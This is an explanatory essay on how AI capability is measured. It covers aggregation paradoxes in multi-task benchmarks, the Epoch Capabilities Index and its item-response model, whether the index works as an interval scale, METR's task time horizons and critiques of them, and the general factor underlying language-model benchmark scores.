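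In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real data. They ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by their average rank in accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 overtook Claude 3 Opus. Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place but left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

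### Diversity against stability

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble with ranks has no general cure. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no rule for combining the tasks' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

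- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on any other model.

Average ranks violate the last condition. The HELM benchmark suite uses a closely related measure, the win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. It violates the condition too. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover average scores, and it doesn't show how severe the problems will be in a real benchmark. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two quantities on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks.

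Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that they could produce without changing the order of the models on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the answers in the answer key with random ones. This brings the scores on a task closer together, which reduces that task's influence on the average. For benchmarks that combine ranks, they took the top fifth of the leaderboard and searched for the set of lower-placed models whose addition would most change the order of those top models.

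More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed the order of 54 percent of model pairs. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks resemble each other more, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12 percent of pairs.

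Part of this result follows from the definitions, since reweighting tasks that all rank the models the same way can't alter the overall ranking. The empirical finding is that real benchmarks do no better than a roughly straight line between two artificial extremes, one that repeats a single task and one with random scores. The changes are also worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt could randomise 99 percent of a task's answer key, which practically deletes the task. When they had to leave at least half of each key intact, the worst change still reversed 13 percent of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, even though it carried no information about the models.

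If models rank differently on different tasks because the tasks require different capabilities, the overall ranking depends on how much weight each task is given, and the scores don't determine those weights.

Gordienko and colleagues asked when a stable ranking is still possible. They treat measures such as accuracy and speed as voters, and model X beats model Y if it does better on more of the measures. This rule satisfies Arrow's last condition, but it can produce circles. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched through sets of three measures and found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

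Circles can't arise if the rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the models can be lined up so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls the further a model is from that point on either side. If the line runs from small models to large ones, the ranking for speed might peak at the small end and the ranking for accuracy at the large end. The condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41 percent. So stable rankings are fairly often available, though an evaluator has to check each case. The result bears only indirectly on capability, because speed and brevity are reasons to prefer a model rather than evidence of what it can do.

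### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these methods handles missing scores well. A model that took only easy tests gets an inflated average, and its rank depends on which other models took the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by estimating test difficulty and model capability together. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks and belongs to Epoch alone.

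The method uses one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent, and it rises towards 100 percent as C moves above D. The slope a determines how quickly it rises. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if it mixes easy and hard questions, because models then gain points gradually.

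The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of success depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Educational testers use it to compare students who took different exams. They usually apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because many sources publish only the total score.

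Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through an example with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, a(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59 percent. On ARC-AGI, it is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives 72 percent. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it is useful over a narrower range.

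Models that have taken more than one test connect the tests to each other. Suppose, for simplicity, that three tests all have a slope of 0.1 and that two models have these scores.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 73% | 27% |

X's 50 percent on the middle test puts it level with that test, and its 88 percent on the easy test puts it 20 points above that one. The middle test is therefore 20 points harder than the easy test. Y's 73 percent on the middle test puts it 10 points above both that test and X, and its 27 percent on the hard test puts it 10 points below that one. X is therefore 20 points below the hard test, and the formula predicts that it would score about 12 percent there.

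This chain of comparisons works only if all three tests draw on the same capability. If Y's developer had trained Y specifically on the kind of problem in the hard test, that test would look easier than it is, and the prediction for X would be too high.

In real data the comparisons never agree perfectly, so the method finds values of C, D and a that fit all the scores reasonably well. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which starts from a wide range of possible values and calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so results on noisier benchmarks count for less. It uses only the scores, not release dates,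 developers or computing power.

The intervals around these scores can be wide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near either end hardly help to locate a model. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to a gain of 0.2 ECI points, and going from 98 to 99 percent to a gain of 3.3. Near the top, a single mislabelled question could therefore move the estimate considerably. Epoch still keeps the extreme scores of models that qualify.

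The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 therefore means halfway between those two models, and the number has no meaning apart from such comparisons. The two anchor models have no interval of their own because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

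### How well the index predicts scores

Ho and colleagues tested the original version with ten-fold cross-validation. They fit the method to nine tenths of the scores, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every score once. The predictions explained 86 percent of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is good for a method that describes each model with one number, but 10 points is a large error when choosing between two similar models.

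The 86 percent also somewhat overstates how well the index works. Much of the variance among scores comes from some benchmarks being far harder than others, and a method can predict that part with little information about the models. Within single benchmarks, the fitted values explained 71 percent of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40. This kind of cross-validation also tests only whether the index can predict missing scores on benchmarks it already includes, which is easier than predicting results on a new kind of task.

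One of the paper's other checks does use data from outside the index. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of METR's models to relate estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest for validation. Estimated capability explained 85 percent of the variance, compared with a median of 62 percent for 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath alone explained 97 percent, but on only about ten models, where a high figure can easily arise by chance.

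The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google on images. A separate analysis of Epoch's data found a second dimension that reflects a similar split.

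In Epoch's 2025 data, ECI is sometimes a poor guide to how an individual model scores on a benchmark. On a mock version of AIME, an American maths competition, GPT-5 nano scored 74 percent with an ECI of 139.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36 percent with an ECI of 138.1. With an ECI gap this small, their scores should differ by at most about 6 percentage points, even on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI. With a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens, Claude scored 78 percent and its ECI rose to 142.5. The index treats the two settings as separate models, so a reader who looks up "Claude Sonnet 4.5" has to know which setting the number describes.

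### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

The ECI has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks still affects how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions would be the same. An index with ten coding tests and one translation test will mostly reflect coding. The overall trend seems robust to the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units per year on the paper's original scale, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included. The scores of individual models, especially specialised ones, could still change. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

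If a developer trains a model on benchmark-like material, the higher scores raise the model's estimated capability, and the published intervals don't allow for this. Ho and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with estimates from benchmarks on which they had not. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. With only nine benchmarks in one set and ten in the other, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

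The index also does not fully meet Arrow's condition about other models. Epoch refits all the data together, so a new model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and so shift the scores of models tested on it long ago. Epoch describes these shifts as slight.

### The leading models

Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, ahead of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A refit or additional results may explain GPT-6 Astra's change from 166 to 169. The 3-point change is larger than its 2-point lead in the earlier ranking, so small differences at the top should be given little weight.

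At this level, most of the older benchmarks are no longer informative. For a model at 174, the formula predicts 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI and 91 percent on WeirdML, and Epoch doesn't count scores that high towards its minimum of four. The leading models' positions therefore depend mainly on the newest and hardest tests. The difficulty of these tests is hard to estimate because few models have done well on them. In 2025, Ho and colleagues thought that their fit probably overestimated it.

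The overall score also hides differences between fields. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A different selection of tasks can also separate models that the ECI rates equally. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance, and used 206 tasks from them. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

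A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The index is better suited to tracking progress over periods that no single benchmark covers. Epoch finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the speedup starting around April 2024. This means that capability itself grew almost twice as fast only if a one-point rise represents the same gain at 120 as at 160.

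## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in capability

Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or a minute. On an *interval* scale, equal differences in number also represent equal differences in what is measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A *ratio* scale, such as kelvins, metres or seconds, has a true zero, so multiples make sense too.

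| Claim about AI | Weakest scale that supports it |
|---|---|
| Model B is more capable than model A | Ordinal |
| Capability is rising faster than it did two years ago | Interval |
| Model B is twice as capable as model A | Ratio |

Suppose three models released a year apart have ECI scores of 130, 140 and 155. The gains are 10 and then 15 points, so progress has sped up. Scores of 130, 145 and 150 would put the models in the same order but show a slowdown. If the ECI is only ordinal, both sets of scores describe the models equally well. If it is an interval scale, we may only multiply the scores by a positive constant or add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The second gain then stays 1.5 times the first.

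Some important claims about the speed of AI progress depend on equal steps meaning equal gains, because "twice as fast" has no definite meaning on an ordinal scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends partly on whether overall capabilities are progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, based partly on the company's faster gains on the ECI.

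### Two steps from a score to a capability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is a trustworthy interval scale. A reader of a benchmark chart has to make two inferences, from the score to the thing the test measures and from that to whatever the reader cares about. Rankings usually stay the same through both inferences even if the relationships are loose, since someone who scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. Differences and multiples are preserved only if both relationships are nearly exact.

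Equal steps in sprinting speed mean equal gains in sprinting ability. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. But if one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50 percent better at maths. Even when one skill can be measured on a ratio scale, the broader ability it contributes to may not be. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed on a ratio scale, but a player who runs 10 percent faster isn't a 10 percent better footballer.

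Chess ratings come closer than most measures to a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. They assume that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent, so strength is on a ratio scale. Evaluators can treat test questions as opponents. A model that answers 33 percent correctly has odds of 1 to 2, and one that answers 50 percent correctly has odds of 1 to 1, which are twice as high. This method works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. On a coding test, the method measures only the odds of solving problems like those on the test. As Lewis points out, a model that beats another on such a test 99.9 percent of the time need not be a thousand times better at coding.

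An ECI point doesn't multiply a model's odds of success by a fixed factor either, because benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch's slopes are 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so ten more points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

### Three scores under four curves

The distances between models in the ECI depend on the *link function*, the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. Epoch uses the logistic curve. Suppose three models score 27, 50 and 88 percent on the same benchmark. Inverting the curve places a model with score p at ln(p/(1 − p)) relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This puts the models at −0.99, 0 and 1.99, so the gap between the top two is 2.0 times the gap between the bottom two.

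Statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, p = 1 − exp(−exp(x)), which rises slowly from zero and approaches 100 percent quickly. On this curve the same models are at −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75, so the upper gap is only 1.4 times the lower one.

| Assumed curve | 27% | 50% | 88% | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | −1.16 | −0.37 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
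| Logistic | −0.99 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Log-log (mirror image of the first) | −0.27 | 0.37 | 2.06 | 2.7 |

All four curves put the models in the same order. If the models came out a year apart, progress doubled in speed under the logistic curve and sped up by 40 percent under the complementary log-log curve. The choice of curve can also determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. If the third model had scored 75 percent, its gain would be 10 percent larger than the second model's under the logistic curve and 12 percent smaller under the complementary log-log curve.

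In principle, data can show which curve is right. Chess ratings were once based on a normal curve but switched to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark data are too noisy to show which curve fits better. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variance in scores, and a straight line cut off at both ends explained 86.8 percent.

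The effect on the whole index is probably smaller than in this example, because each model's position depends on several benchmarks of different difficulty. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. He expects it to change the distance between two neighbouring models, such as Gemini 3 and 3.1, but not the broad trend.

### Tests made for the models of the day

Lewis worries more about how benchmarks are made, because test makers aim for problems that separate the current best models. If AI progress were slowing down but each new benchmark spread a narrower range of ability over its scale from 0 to 100, scores would keep climbing at the usual pace.

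The ECI's slopes guard against this by making a gain on a test with a narrow range count for less. But to distinguish slower progress from narrower tests, the method has to assume that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, Lewis says, the result is close to Mokken scaling, a psychometric method that recovers only a ranking.

The content of the tests also changes. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards. So did reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are particularly good at such tasks. An index that adds many of these tests gives more weight to what the new models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fitting procedure doesn't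 pull slopes towards zero.

This fits his suspicion but doesn't confirm it, as he admits. The new tests may distinguish better between models, in which case the index properly corrects for the difference. Older tests may also look shallow because most of the data come from recent models, which score near the top on them.

People's impressions of models don't settle whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. In the original version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later one less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on the older models, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the mismatch. Lewis argues that the relative sizes came from the modelling assumptions, so nobody should have expected them to match people's impressions.

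### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring tasks by time seems to avoid this problem, since an hour is the same length anywhere on the scale and zero hours is a true zero. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the length of a task on how long it takes human professionals. METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

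Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of two hours and an α of 1 would succeed on 80 percent of 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of human time replaces estimated difficulty.

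The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

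In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

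### Criticisms of the time horizon

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph of these horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because the tasks it tests are mostly software work. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

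The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR agrees, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. It also says its times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer more than someone who knows the project. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

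Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the METR trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. He converts the models' ECI scores into expected horizons rather than using METR's own measurements. At 80 percent success, these expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so gaps of this size don't contradict its account. Naam's finding about growth is harder to reconcile with that account, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, neither the length of METR's horizons nor their growth rate applies to ordinary work.

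METR has tried to widen its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Earlier versions had a serious shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. As a result, the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were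 unreliable with that set.

Measured horizons also depend on the mix of tasks. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models were the same.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and allowed for differences between human testers. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If all human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate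 stays the same. This no longer holds if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for such an error.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. The analysis covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

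METR's figures are about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so much of the progress between them falls in this flat stretch. If Fithian is right, a doubling since then probably represents more progress than an earlier one. But his scale of difficulty also comes from item response theory, so it still depends on the link function.

### The same years on different scales

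On a linear scale, the ECI rises fairly steadily while time horizons rise faster and faster. Lewis argues that both charts show much the same thing. METR gives each model the same tasks, and the logarithm of a model's horizon closely follows the share of tasks it solves, with every extra 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon therefore removes most of the contrast with the ECI.

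He suspects that the exponential growth reflects how people work as much as how AI improves. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, a model that climbs steadily by one step every four months will also double its time horizon every four months. Psychologists find that completion times vary multiplicatively with a person's ability and a problem's difficulty. A task's duration then depends on who does it, so a task that takes one group of testers two hours might take a more able group one hour.

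Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one version update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293. The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any quantity that keeps doubling will eventually produce similar comparisons.

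Someone could accept the odd results and say that capability really is growing exponentially, since time is what work requires. Lewis replies that, on this view, a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate becomes many orders of magnitude better at maths. Few people would have said so before seeing the graph, though the claim is not absurd.

Both measures show a speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to four measures. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, with progress roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that WeirdML is unlike the tasks developers have concentrated on because it allows only five attempts and no external tools.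 WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

Lewis doubts that the agreement is independent confirmation. METR's original set combined very short software actions with longer tasks. A longer task resembles a chain of short ones, so small differences in reliability become large differences in success. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step chain 36 percent of the time, while one at 98 percent completes it 67 percent of the time. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks, much as the ECI might speed up when steeper reasoning benchmarks enter it. Fithian's result is evidence against this explanation for progress beyond 30 minutes, so the measured speedup is unlikely to be only an effect of the tests.

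A third measure, log-perplexity, gives a different result from both. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Its units are exact, but they measure prediction rather than capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A METR research note found no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as written reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in the underlying model's predictions.

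The trend also depends on whose models are on the chart. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) finds that the ECI's speedup in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. That later speedup may have the same cause as OpenAI's, training for reasoning, rather than being a sign that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. Even a perfect interval scale would not show which explanation is right.

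### If only the order can be trusted

Temperature measurement once had similar problems. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers that agreed at two points disagreed in between, until theory and measurement together produced a better scale. Lewis allows that AI evaluation might develop a better scale in the same way, but it has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

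For now, researchers can still learn a lot from the order of the models alone. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model leads, when a model sets a record or when one company overtakes another. If one developer reaches a certain level in January and a rival reaches it in July, the rival is six months behind, whatever score that level has on the scale. As long as the tests rank the models correctly, researchers can therefore measure in months how far open models trail closed ones, and whether the lag is shrinking.

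METR's doubling time is also meaningful as a claim about how long the tested tasks take humans, because hours are a ratio scale. It is doubtful whether a doubling of task length is also a doubling of capability.

People can sometimes rank the gaps between levels as well as the levels themselves. Lewis's example is that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. Nearly everyone would also agree that AI advanced more between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 than between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That is enough to reject hours as equal units of capability, but not to establish that progress has doubled in speed. If points at the top of the ECI's range were worth half as much as points lower down, a doubling in the rate of ECI gains would be no acceleration. Nobody has shown that they are worth that much less, but Lewis found that newer benchmarks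 have slopes 1.5 to 2 times as steep, which makes an error of that size conceivable. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which ranges from 1.3 to 3, is therefore better evidence that progress has sped up than that its speed has doubled.

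## Why one dimension explains most benchmark results

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to test different things. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models will rank in maths almost as well as another maths test does.

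This is why a single number such as the ECI fits the data well. The good fit doesn't show that the number stands for a single ability, because several other processes produce the same correlations.

### From correlations to a general factor

Researchers usually summarise such correlations with principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models. The second varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

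Suppose we have three tests, any two of which correlate at 0.7, and we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. The total variance is then 3. The first component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, or 80 percent of the total. The other two components have 10 percent each. With uncorrelated tests, every component would have a third. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is

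[1 + (k − 1) · r] / k.

The share therefore mostly restates the average correlation, but it also depends on the number of tests. If r is 0.5, the first component accounts for 62.5 percent of the variance with four tests and 51 percent with fifty, so a high share from a few benchmarks is less impressive than it looks.

Researchers call the first component a general factor if nearly all tests have a positive weight in it. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the first general factor in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and called it g, for general intelligence. People's scores on different tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

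*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two meanings of g. One is the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, which is well established. The other is a single mental capacity that causes the pattern, and psychologists still dispute whether it exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without such a capacity if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. A later theory attributes the correlations to separate abilities helping each other develop.

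### How strong the factor is in language models

In the best-known early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, because theories of human intelligence include them. But that structure didn't fit the data, so they settled on the general factor and one other that combined knowledge and reading.

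Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. The tests were long and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little random error. The tests were also less varied than a human intelligence test and included no spatial tasks. They called the factor "artificial general ability" because the models may have shown learned achievement rather than intelligence.

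Studies of newer models have found much the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports 73.7 percent for eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of them for agents, all run under the same harness. Strong factors appear within narrower fields too. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, one factor explains 81.5 percent of the variance across six creative domains, and it remains after the researchers control for reasoning ability.

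*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the largest recent collection of scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though it contains only 23 percent of the possible scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points. Their method describes each model by its average and two other numbers. In the parts of the data with no gaps, the first component explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance. But these parts are small, and one has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, which makes a high share easier to reach.

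In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and range from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single kind of test dominates. The second component is barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

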